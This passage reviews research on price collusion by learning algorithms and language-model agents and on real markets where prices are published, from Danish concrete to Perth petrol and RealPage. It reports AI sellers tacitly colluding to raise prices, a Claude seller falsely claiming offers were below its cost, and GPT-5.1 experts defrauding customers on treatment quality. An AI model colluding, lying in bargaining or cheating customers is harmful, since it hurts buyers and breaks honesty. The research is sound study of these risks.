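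A joint plan to create a bubble is harder to coordinate than ordinary collusion. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) gives two reasons. Once the bubble is large, the speculators no longer have an incentive to follow the plan, presumably because each would like to sell before the others. And if one speculator spoils the plan early and no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish that speculator. When trend following was strong, the agents settled on a more elaborate set of price triggers that overcame both obstacles, without communicating.

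Collusion and manipulation therefore occur together here, and public prices aid both, because the speculators use them to check on one another and the trend followers use them to decide what to buy. Hiding unfilled orders wouldn't help, because the misleading prices come from real trades. More public information about the asset's value might help, but only if trend followers paid attention to it.

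The result depends on the assumption that trend followers keep chasing prices even as they lose money. Real investors might stop, which would leave the speculators with nobody to exploit. Goldstein argues that experiments on software are unusually credible because an algorithm cannot distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true, but the algorithm's behaviour also depends on the other traders in the simulation, so they have to be realistic too.

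### A market maker that publishes its terms

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, 2025) models one market maker, which stands ready to buy and sell, and one "taker", such as a pension fund. The maker is the leader. In each round it sets and publishes how strongly a purchase will raise the price and how strongly a sale will lower it. The taker sees these terms before deciding how much to trade. Both sides' strategies can depend on the price and on what each of them owns.

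A purchase of Q units raises the price by α√Q, where α is one of the maker's published terms. Suppose the price is 10, α is 0.5, the maker owns 60 units and the taker owns 40. The taker buys 4 units, which raises the price to 11, and pays 11 for each. At the new price, the taker's wealth has risen by 40 and the maker's by 60. Both are richer on paper, although the asset's underlying value hasn't changed.

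Foscari and colleagues define collusion as a price that stays above this underlying value, so their measure isn't directly comparable with the collusion index. Their agents use gradient ascent, adjusting their strategies in small steps in whichever direction raises their expected wealth. The maker learns to let purchases move the price more and sales move it less. Foscari and colleagues prove that the agents reach overpricing in a finite time and never leave it, even without punishment, messages or concern for the future.

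The result depends on what the agents own. In a futures market, one side's gain on a contract is the other side's loss, so total holdings are zero and a higher price can't benefit both. The agents therefore have no shared incentive to raise the price, and the model predicts that they will compete.

It is debatable whether this is collusion in the usual sense. The gains exist only as long as nobody has to sell a large holding, and the number of units traded shrinks towards zero as the price climbs. Foscari and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and don't expect real prices to rise without limit. They also don't compare published terms with hidden ones. Hiding the terms would make it harder for the taker to plan a trade, but both agents would still own the asset and gain from a higher price.

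The model also has only one market maker, so nobody can offer the taker better terms. A rival maker might attract orders by publishing terms under which trades moved the price less, which could limit the overpricing. But a rival that also owned the asset would gain from a higher price too. Foscari and colleagues leave markets with several makers and takers to future research.

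## Experiments with language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model has learned from a huge amount of text before it sets its first price. Each period, the researchers' program sends it a prompt with its goal, the market's recent history and any notes it wrote for itself last time, and it replies with a price. In most experiments the model itself doesn't change, so it adapts only because each new prompt contains more history. Some researchers also train the model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat replies that earned more profit.

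Language-model agents receive a broadcast as extra text in the prompt. This avoids a problem with Q-learners, whose tables of estimates grow when a broadcast is added, making comparisons between them harder to interpret. But a language-model agent's response depends on how the model processes the words and numbers in its prompt, including ones that shouldn't matter.

### Two sellers that read a price history

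Several later experiments borrow their design from *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), in which OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market. Each prompt listed both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, along with the agent's own sales and profit. Fish and colleagues told each agent to maximise long-run profit but didn't give it the demand formula, mention collusion or reveal that its rival was software. The sellers couldn't send messages.

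The agents' notes to themselves mattered. A GPT-4 seller with no competitors found the monopoly price in all 12 runs, but in only six when the program erased the seller's notes each period.

With two sellers, prices settled above the competitive level within 300 periods, or about ten months on the film exchange. The objection that agents learn too slowly to threaten real markets is therefore much weaker for language models than for Q-learners.

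A few words in the prompt changed how far prices rose. Fish and colleagues ran each version of the prompt 21 times. When the prompt included a reminder not to do anything that would undermine profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level. When it included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, the average profit implies a collusion index of about 0.55. They also told agents with this second prompt that early profit is better than later profit. In theory this should make collusion harder, but the average price stayed at about 1.69, and the agents mentioned price wars more often in their notes.

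In February 2026 they repeated the profitability prompt with GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit implies an index of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt but still charged well above the competitive price of 1.47.

To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a warning to avoid price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while inserting sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that can't explain why they had opposite effects. Notes about avoiding price wars therefore seem to keep prices up, although the effect is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

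### Bidders that know the winning bid

Fish and colleagues also ran a first-price auction with two GPT-4 bidders that valued the item equally. After each auction, the bidders learned the minimum bid that would have won, the same feedback that restored competition among Banchio and Skrzypacz's Q-learners.

Here the result depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt stated that lower bids mean lower payments, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction. If the two bidders won equally often, the average winning bid was about 77% of the value. When the prompt stated that higher bids win more often, each bidder earned 0.6%. Perfect collusion at a bid near zero would earn each bidder 50%, so the collusion index is about 0.23 with the first wording and 0.01 with the second.

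There were only 12 runs of each version, and all included the feedback, so bids might have been even lower without it. But the experiment shows that this disclosure doesn't guarantee competitive bidding. Unlike those Q-learners, a language model doesn't automatically use the winning bid to reassess its other options.

### Four models in one market

Lee extended the pricing design to four sellers and to Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and a DeepSeek model. Lee used the cheapest available version of each, with as little reasoning as its settings allowed. The sellers set prices simultaneously, and each prompt showed all four sellers' prices for the last 20 periods.

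Lee tested 11 market compositions, running each 20 times for 200 periods and measuring results over the last 50. In markets that paired two different models, each model controlled two sellers.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
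| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT captured none because its prices were above the monopoly level of 2.05, which left buyers worse off than under a monopoly.

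The opening prices explain much of the pattern. Gemini always started at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices fell for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. Four of the all-Gemini markets stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative outcome. GPT sellers kept adjusting towards their rivals' latest prices, and two GPT sellers in a market were usually enough to keep its prices from settling.

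Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Adding Gemini tended to raise the index, but no particular mixture had a significant effect in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than any single result.

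### The price leader earns less

Gemini did more than any other model to keep prices high, yet it earned the least of the three models that colluded. In its markets with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller would earn a profit of 0.167 per period under the demand formula, and each DeepSeek seller 0.197. A single Gemini seller could have raised its profit to about 0.187 by matching DeepSeek's price, if no other seller reacted. But Gemini seldom did this, and once prices had settled, it lowered its price after only 22% of new undercuts.

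The models ranked the same way across all the pairings, with DeepSeek first, then Claude, Gemini and GPT. When all four competed, Claude finished slightly ahead of DeepSeek, and Gemini still trailed both. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 sellers different prompts, the seller with the profitability prompt charged more and earned less than the one with the undercutting prompt.

The followers priced slightly below the leader and took some of its customers, whereas in Rotemberg and Saloner's theory of price leadership, the follower matches the leader's price and leading is profitable. Gemini led only in a loose sense, because it set its price at the same time as everyone else and influenced later prices by starting high.

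Lee's sellers saw their own profits but not their rivals', so Gemini had no direct sign that the others were earning more. A seller that learned how much profit it was losing by leading might stop, which would probably lower prices for everyone.

Lee never hid any prices, so the experiment shows how leadership works when prices are visible, not whether making them visible causes high prices. Running the same markets again without rivals' prices in the prompts would test that.

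A price leader might also broadcast messages. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let three sellers send one another a short public message with each price. Over ten rounds, prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, none of five when the prompt added advice to value long-term returns, and three of five when it also gave the agents a patient personality. Five runs per prompt are too few to show much about the prompts' effects, and because there was no version without messages, the experiment can't show whether messages helped raise prices or keep them high.

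### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Lee's settled sellers rarely reacted to being undercut, which is unusual for a cartel. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for punishment by forcing a 10% price cut in a copy of a running market and comparing the rival's prices with those in the original. Both versions use the same random numbers, which largely isolates the effect of the cut.

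A rival that cared only about current profit would match roughly 30% to 40% of the price cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement if it exceeds that range and the cut loses money.

They used this test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, after training it by reinforcement in Calvano and colleagues' two-seller market. The training method runs a group of sessions and makes choices more likely if they earned more than the group's average. The agents trained against one of three partners:

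- a copy of the agent itself
- a tit-for-tat seller, which copied the agent's last price
- a "cheater", which kept undercutting the monopoly price unless the agent started a costly price war

Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. In the first training run of each kind, they found:

| Training partner | Collusion index | Share of a 10% cut that the rival followed | Did undercutting pay? |
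|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.10 | 0% | No clear gain or loss |
| Tit-for-tat seller | 0.96 | 0% | Yes |
| Cheater | 0.96 | 100% | No |

Agents that trained against copies of themselves settled on a fixed price of about 1.50, close to the competitive level, and ignored their rival. They could see the rival's prices, so visibility alone didn't lead to collusion. The copies never cheated systematically during training, so the agents had no reason to react to the prices they saw.

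The other two pairs both charged 2.00, so an observer couldn't have told them apart. The agents trained against tit-for-tat had learned not to undercut, but hadn't learned how to respond if a rival did. The agents trained against the cheater had learned to copy their rival's last price, which can deter undercutting even though they learned it for another reason.

This deterrence is fragile. Under the market's demand formula, two sellers charging 2.00 earn 0.333 each. A seller that drops to 1.80 for one period earns 0.421, a gain of 0.088. If it then returns to 2.00 while its rival copies the cut, it earns 0.237, a loss of about 0.097. A cut of this size therefore roughly breaks even unless the low prices persist. Undercutting by 10% lost money in only four of the nine training runs against the cheater.

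None of the language models learned to fight the price war that would have stopped the cheater, although doing so would have been profitable. The models tried it between 5 and 23 times in each of the nine training runs, out of about 40,000 responses to cheating. Q-learners, which try every price, learned it in 49 of 50 runs, but they had about 30 times as much experience.

Copying is easier for a language model because the rival's price is already in the prompt. Tran and Yu tested this by adding a line to the prompt with a "reference price" of 1.34, which is below the competitive level. Most of the trained agents opened at that price, and 12 of the 19 Qwen3-0.6B agents kept charging it instead of the price they had learned.

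The most useful result for someone deciding whether to publish a leader's price may be that a number in the prompt can pull an agent's price towards it even if the number carries no information about demand or rivals. Tran and Yu tested only a low number, but if a high one works the same way, the large film seller could raise prices just by having the exchange display its offer.

The researchers also tested larger models without extra training. Of nine pricing set-ups, only the one using GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Many of the other models' prices shifted relative to the benchmarks when the researchers multiplied the currency by ten, which should make no difference to a strategic seller.

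These results weaken one of Fish and colleagues' arguments. They found that a seller's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, and they took this as consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu reproduced the pattern with a model prompted to care only about the current period, which gave it no reason to punish a rival. But a small trained model is a poor guide to what the best current models could learn, so the training results may not carry over to them.

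### Revealing costs and values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) vary only what agents know. The market's designer acts as the leader and decides how much true information to give each agent about the others' costs and values.

They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three markets. In the trading market, two agents exchange goods and can send up to eight messages in total. In the bargaining market, a buyer and a seller negotiate the price of one item. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price at the same time, and a buyer and seller trade if the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price.

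There were three levels of disclosure. At the lowest, agents knew only their own costs or values. Partial disclosure added a ranking of the others' preferences, values or costs, or in bargaining, whether a profitable deal existed. Full disclosure added the exact figures. The table gives some of the larger effects on total gains, as a percentage of the most that trade could have produced:

| Market | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
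|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trading | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Trading | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

Full disclosure lowered total gains in the auction for nine of the ten models. Suppose a buyer values an item at 80 and the seller's cost is 40. If both know this, the seller might ask for 70 and the buyer might bid 50, each hoping for most of the gain. They then don't trade and lose the total gain of 40. If they had known only a ranking, the seller might have asked for 55 and the buyer might have bid 65, and they would have traded at 60.

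This isn't collusion, since the sellers don't profit from the trades they lose. It may also be a problem mainly for beginners, because the auction ran only once. Agents that faced the same rivals every day could learn to ask for less.

In the trading market, full disclosure helped some models find better exchanges but led others to demand more. GPT-6 Sol made more counteroffers that raised its own gain but reduced the total gain. In markets where the second agent had more room to make such counteroffers, full disclosure raised that agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points and lowered its partner's by 22.5.

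Exact values became more useful as the market became more complicated. With ten goods to trade, nine of the ten models did better under full disclosure than under partial disclosure. The film exchange, with one standard product, is closer to the simple markets where exact values often did harm.

A platform could also keep the figures private and use them to suggest deals. Erdogan and colleagues tried this with four of the models, adding a mediator whose goal was to maximise total gains. Either agent could refuse the deal it proposed. Total gains were close to the maximum when the mediator had the exact values. Agents that negotiated directly did better with partial disclosure. The film exchange could try something similar, but its sellers would have a reason to misstate their costs, whereas the mediator in the experiment received the true values.

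### When only one side knows

Huang and colleagues list exploiting privileged information among the risks from groups of AI agents. An agent that knows the other side's limit can take most of the gain by making an extreme offer. This is hard bargaining and need not involve deception.

In Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining market, the value of such knowledge depended on who could make an offer. With a limit of two messages, one agent proposes a price and the other can only accept or refuse. When the seller went first, giving it alone the exact figures raised its gain for all ten models, compared with partial disclosure to both sides. When the buyer went first, giving the seller the same information left it no better off, and sometimes worse off, for nine of the ten. These comparisons don't fully isolate the effect of the seller's extra information, because the buyer also lost its partial information.

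Full disclosure, which tells both sides everything, didn't make the outcome fair either. GPT-5.1 sellers that moved first received 69% of the gain under partial disclosure and 97% under full disclosure. When they moved second, their share fell from 27% to almost nothing. Allowing six messages instead of two made the split under full disclosure more even for several models, presumably because the other side could make a counteroffer.

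In the auction, Erdogan and colleagues gave everyone the rankings and then gave exact figures to buyers only, sellers only or both. They tested four models, and with each one the side with the extra information took a larger share of the gains. A large film seller would probably benefit too if it alone could see the other sellers' costs and the buyers' limits, although a larger share can be worth less if the total gains shrink.

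### Lying about a cost

One of the bargaining conversations contains a clearly false statement. The seller, run by Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, run by GPT-5.1, valued the item at 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure.

1. The buyer offered 23.3. The seller replied that its cost was higher than that and asked for 45.
2. The buyer raised its offer to 25. The seller said this was also below its cost, although its private explanation correctly calculated a profit of 2.6. It asked for 34.
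3. The buyer reasoned privately that the seller's cost was probably somewhat above 25, and raised its offer to 26.
4. The seller refused, again saying the offer was below its cost, and both sides earned nothing.

The false claim appeared in the buyer's reasoning just before it raised its offer, but the buyer might have offered 26 anyway. Erdogan and colleagues do not treat the case as proof of persuasion or intent to deceive. The lie also backfired, since the last offer would have given the seller 3.6.

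Full disclosure would have made this lie pointless, because the buyer would have seen the seller's cost. In another conversation, with full disclosure, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share from 27% to 93%. Its partner objected, and they reached a fairer deal. These are only two conversations, but they support the idea that disclosure curbs manipulation when it lets the other side check a claim. Seeing exact figures also led some agents to demand more than the other side would accept, so a designer may have to choose between preventing lies and preventing failed trades.

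### Sellers that can cheat on quality

In some markets, customers can't tell whether they got what they needed. A mechanic may charge for a major repair the car didn't need, or charge for a major repair but do only a minor one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses GPT-5.1 to simulate such a market with four experts and four customers.

Each customer has a large or a small problem with equal probability, and only the expert knows which. A major treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a minor one costs 2 and solves only a small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and a customer who stays away receives 1.6. Experts post a price for each treatment, and customers see the prices before choosing an expert.

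Erlei and Meub compared three conditions. With no rules, an expert can provide one treatment and charge for the other. With verification, the customer can confirm which treatment the expert provided, so the expert has to charge the price of that treatment. But verification doesn't reveal which treatment the customer needed, so the expert can still provide a minor treatment for a major problem. With liability, the expert has to solve the problem.

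In principle, posted prices should help customers work out whether an expert will cheat. With verification, experts whose prompts gave them no particular goal charged about 4 for a minor treatment and 7 for a major one. They made a profit of 2 on the minor treatment and only 1 on the major one, so they had a reason to give everyone the minor treatment. If they did, a customer could expect 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1, but every customer went to an expert even though staying away paid 1.6.

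When the prompt told experts to maximise their own payoff, they charged 5 for one treatment and 9 for the other. They made 3 on either, which should have removed the reason to cheat. An honest expert would have left customers with 3 on average, but no customers came. Many of these experts planned to cheat anyway, so customers were right to stay away, but they seem to have based their decision on how high the prices were rather than on the incentives those prices gave experts.

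Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and nearly all customers took part, but fraud remained widespread. Erlei and Meub also varied whether customers could recognise individual experts from one round to the next. The highest possible total income for the market over 16 rounds is 384. The averages from 15 runs of each version were:

| Experts' goal | Can customers recognise experts? | No rules | Verification |
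|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Yes | 155 | 201 |
| Own payoff | No | 244 | 158 |
| None stated | Yes | 322 | 242 |
| None stated | No | 234 | 129 |

Verification raised total income in only one of the four cases. It stopped experts from charging for treatments they hadn't provided, but prices were higher on average and experts kept giving minor treatments to customers with large problems.

Letting customers recognise experts had mixed effects too. With no rules and self-interested experts, customers earned a combined 55 when they could recognise experts and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned about 102 by staying away for all 16 rounds. Customers who could recognise experts had the information to avoid dishonest ones but kept going back whenever the price was low enough.

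The experts' instructions made more difference than the extra information. Experts told to care about fairness or total payoff rarely cheated by giving too little treatment, and total income with no rules rose to between 340 and 350. Experts told to care about total payoff charged so little that they lost money, so real firms would be unlikely to choose that instruction. In one-round markets with liability, every customer took part and experts solved every problem, although experts without a social goal still overcharged when they could.

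## Observation of real markets where prices or bids are published

Researchers can rarely switch publication on and off in a real market, so they have to estimate what would have happened without it. In some markets they have studied, the published information changed, which gives fairly direct evidence, but people rather than software set the prices there. The best evidence on pricing software comes from German petrol stations, where prices were public throughout.

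### Publishing secret discounts

In the early 1990s, Danish sellers of ready-mixed concrete posted rigid list prices but gave individual customers large, confidential discounts. The Competition Council, Denmark's antitrust authority, hoped that buyers would get better deals if they knew what others paid. In October 1993 it decided to publish prices from invoices. Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard studied the result in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997).

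The Council covered two standard grades of concrete at 18 production sites in three regions. About once a quarter it published each site's list price, average price and average of the five lowest prices, usually three months late. The average price of these grades rose by 15–20% within a year, while general inflation was 1–2%. Prices at competing sites also moved closer together.

Construction was recovering at the time, so Albaek and colleagues checked whether demand or costs could explain the price increase. Concrete production grew by almost 20% in 1994 but stayed below its 1991 level. The industry had produced over 50% more in 1987 while using only about 41% of its capacity, so a shortage is unlikely. Wages and energy prices barely moved, and cement became cheaper.

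The regional pattern also suggests that publication raised prices. Prices rose much more around Aarhus, where the sampled plants supplied nearly the whole city, than in the other two regions. In Copenhagen the Council sampled only half the plants, and in northern Jutland the sampled plants were too far apart to compete much. But the invoice data start only in January 1994, so they don't show whether prices were already rising before the scheme.

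The Council stopped publishing in 1996, acknowledging that the gap between list and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose. The three-month delay in publication apparently didn't protect buyers. This fits the theory, because delaying retaliation by three months discounts it by only three months' interest, which is too little to weaken the threat much.

### Signals in anonymous bids

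About ten minutes after each hour, Alberta's electricity operator published a Historical Trading Report that listed every price and quantity offered for that hour, without naming the generators. Generators could change their prices until two hours before delivery, so a firm that read the report at 6:10 a.m. could first respond in its offers for the hour starting at 9.

In 2013 the province's market monitor accused large generators of "tagging" their offers with number patterns that revealed who they were. Brown, Eckert and Lin (2018), in *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, found patterns at two firms:

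- **TransCanada** used a fixed set of price endings for each day. On the first of the month they were 6 cents plus multiples of 9 cents, such as .06, .15 and .24. The endings then shifted daily, and the sequence restarted on the eighth. A rival that attributed every matching high-priced offer to TransCanada would have been right 82–87% of the time.
- **Capital Power** sometimes made a series of high offers exactly a dollar apart, such as $936, $937 and $938. This pattern was harder to recognise, and most large rivals would have been right only about a third of the time.

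TransCanada dropped its pattern in August 2013, the month the monitor published its accusation.

At least two firms seem to have used the report. After rivals suddenly moved a large amount of electricity to high prices, ATCO and Capital Power were more likely to do the same four hours later, the earliest they could have responded using the report. The probability rose by 2.5 percentage points for ATCO, from an average of 12.1%, and by 2.2 points for Capital Power, from 6.2%. TransCanada showed no clear response at four hours.

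This timing is good evidence that firms read the report, but not that they colluded. A generator could use the same information to choose its own most profitable price. The patterns may also have been innocent. Brown and Eckert (2019), in *Pricing Patterns in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, note that firms may use them to find their own offers in public data, or that bored employees may have created them.

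Brown and Eckert therefore tested whether each firm was making the most profitable offers it could, given what its rivals were offering. ATCO was, but TransCanada and Capital Power could both have expected to earn more by changing their offers. In hours when Capital Power used its pattern, it gave up as much as 18.5% of its average hourly profit by not lowering some of its prices. A firm has little reason to do this unless it expects rivals to keep their prices high too. This is the strongest evidence of coordination in Alberta, although the test covers only profits in the hourly market and could miss other benefits of a high price, such as better terms on later contracts.

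*Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power*, by Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, estimates that the price changes generators made after the last report available to them raised electricity prices by 4.2% between 2010 and 2015, costing consumers about $1.14 billion. The estimate comes from removing those changes and recalculating the market price.

That figure is uncertain because it includes price changes that firms may have made in response to other news, such as a power plant failure. Firms might also have made different initial offers if they had known they couldn't adjust them later, as Brown and colleagues point out about this kind of calculation. Another reason for some caution is that Olmstead and Ayres worked for the monitor that wanted the report abolished.

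In May 2017 the Alberta Utilities Commission ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. A majority of the commission concluded that the report had increased market power in some conditions and could help firms signal to one another, but did not find that it had helped them coordinate in any specific instance. Ending the report probably did little harm. *Wholesale Price Prediction* (Brown, Eckert and Silveira, 2025) found that it improved firms' price forecasts only minimally, though better forecasts had been a major argument for keeping it.

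Removing names from the film exchange's prices would probably offer even less protection, because it has only four sellers.

### A price leader that taught its rivals

In Perth, a leader coordinated the petrol market using public prices that identified each seller. Since 2001, retailers have had to send the next day's prices to a state government website by 2 p.m. The website publishes them that afternoon, and stations must charge them for 24 hours from 6 a.m. Retailers therefore set each day's prices simultaneously and can then see exactly what everyone else chose.

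Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, used over 1.6 million daily prices to trace how BP, the largest retailer with about 22% of stations, led the others. Petrol prices in Perth jumped sharply and then fell a little each day until the next jump. BP gradually got its rivals to jump on the same day every week:

1. In April 2009, BP began raising its prices on Wednesdays. Its rivals followed on Thursdays.
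2. In August, Caltex switched to Fridays and the others followed. BP stuck to Wednesdays for four months, which left its petrol 10–15% more expensive than its rivals' for two days each week. It then gave up, and the price cycle became unstable.
3. In early 2010, BP raised prices on a Thursday for one week. Its main rivals moved to Thursdays the following week, while BP went back to leading on Wednesdays with some of its stations.
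4. BP occasionally skipped its Wednesday increase to see whether rivals would raise prices on Thursday without it. In the first of these tests, Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday. In later ones they moved on Thursday with BP.
5. By August 2012, BP no longer needed to lead.

The retailers also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a litre each day between jumps. The average margin rose from 4.85 to 10.01 cents a litre after March 2010, but margins were rising across Australia. Relative to other cities, Perth's margin grew by 19% to 64%, depending on the comparison period.

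Like Gemini in Lee's experiments, BP faced the problem that a price leader loses customers until others follow. It limited this loss by raising prices first at fewer stations over time and, from 2011, changing which stations went first. The website probably helped, because rivals could see a price rise anywhere in the city.

Prices had been public for eight years before this coordination began, so publication alone didn't cause it. Byrne and de Roos describe how the retailers used public prices to communicate, but they can't show how much publication raised margins because they have no comparable period of hidden prices.

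### Sharing prices only with competitors

UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports research by the economist David Byrne on six large petrol retailers in Melbourne. The retailers shared their prices with one another in near real time through a private platform run by Informed Sources. Revenue management staff, not algorithms, set the prices. Margins rose by about 30% between 2007 and 2013.

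The retailers took about five years to settle on a pricing pattern. Coles and BP raised prices first, and Woolworths waited a few hours before following, gaining customers in the meantime. When Woolworths waited too long, Coles and BP cut their prices, once keeping them below wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne thinks Perth's retailers coordinated faster because they could change prices only once a day, so they didn't have to bargain over how many hours a follower could wait. The film exchange's fixed daily schedule could also speed up coordination.

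Australia's competition regulator took the price-sharing platform Informed Sources to court in 2014. Coles left the platform under a settlement in December 2015, which created a natural experiment. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found that price competition weakened after Coles lost access to its rivals' detailed prices.

In *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2024) explain this by "strategic ignorance". A firm that can't see rivals' price cuts can't quickly respond to them, so it is in effect committed to its price. If that price is high, rivals can raise theirs too and still be cheaper. They therefore warn that removing only one participant from a price-sharing platform may not be an effective remedy.

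The opposite happened in Siegieda's simulation, where blinding one of two Q-learning sellers cut the collusion index by more than half. This is possibly because Siegieda's sellers offered identical goods, so the blind seller lost every sale when its rival undercut it. A petrol station with a convenient location keeps some customers even when it charges more. The film exchange therefore shouldn't assume that hiding prices from only some sellers would lower prices.

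### Pricing software in a market with public prices

Germany's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels makes petrol prices public in real time so that drivers can find cheap stations. The evidence on the scheme is mixed. Ralf Dewenter, Ulrich Heimeshoff and Hendrik Lüth found that prices rose after it began in 2013. Felix Montag, Alina Sagimuldina and Christoph Winter later compared German stations with French ones and found that margins fell, especially where local radio stations also reported prices. This suggests that publication helps more when buyers hear about the prices.

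Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied its effect on margins. No public record showed which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to oil prices and local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in mid-2017.

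Stations that bought the software may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their margins. The researchers therefore used each brand's adoption rate to predict whether an individual station would adopt the software, because a brand's head office might subsidise it for all its stations regardless of local market conditions. This approach is reasonable, but it would be misleading if the brands that promoted the software also changed something else at the same time.

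The estimates changed between versions of the study. Assad gave the well-known figure of 28% in a working paper, while Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise the later results:

| Comparison | Working paper | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of adoption | 9%, only where a station had competitors | About 15% |
| One of two stations adopts | No change | No increase |
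| All stations in a small market adopt | 28% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Adoption didn't raise margins at stations without local competitors, so better forecasting or more efficient pricing probably doesn't explain the increase. In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This could be learned punishment or simple price matching.

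These figures measure the effect of adopting software, not of publishing prices. Prices were public before and after adoption, for adopters and non-adopters alike, so none of the comparisons shows what would have happened if they had been hidden. Publication may still have contributed to the effect, because it gives the software data to train on and lets it monitor rivals perfectly, as Clark and Ershov note. To measure that contribution, researchers would need to compare stations that use similar software but differ in whether their prices are public.

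Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, had people and previously trained Q-learning agents sell in the same simple laboratory market. With two sellers, two algorithms colluded more than two people did, while a person and an algorithm charged about as much as two people. With three sellers, a market with one algorithm was more competitive than a market with only people. The two-seller result matches the German finding that margins rose only when both stations adopted algorithmic pricing.

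Still, nobody outside the software companies knows what the German algorithms do, so the higher margins don't confirm the Q-learning simulations in particular. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Werner cites a survey in which the vendors of 27% of third-party pricing tools for online sellers claimed to use self-learning algorithms, but such claims may be partly marketing.

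### RealPage and the law on shared rent data

Software from the data provider RealPage recommends rents to landlords using rent and occupancy figures, many of them private, that they send the company. By 2023, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, according to Clark and Ershov. The plaintiffs argue that landlords used the software to coordinate on higher rents. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, in which competitors coordinate through a shared supplier without talking to each other.

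Wang and Ye cite a 2024 study by Calder-Wang and Kim as evidence that using such information can raise rents and tenants' spending. Higher rents alone don't prove coordination, because landlords who learn that demand is strong may raise rents even if each acts independently. Landlords also aren't obliged to follow RealPage's recommendations.

The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. As proposed, it would:

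- bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent
- allow private data for training the software only if the data are at least 12 months old
- require RealPage to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- appoint a monitor to check compliance.

The 12-month delay is four times as long as the one that failed to protect Danish concrete buyers, but the restrictions on how the software works may matter more than the delay. The data restrictions cover only private data, so they wouldn't prevent coordination through public prices, as happened in Perth.

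California and New York also passed laws in 2025. California's covers all industries and prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing another business into adopting the price such an algorithm recommends. New York's applies only to housing and prohibits software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents. RealPage sued to block the New York law that November.

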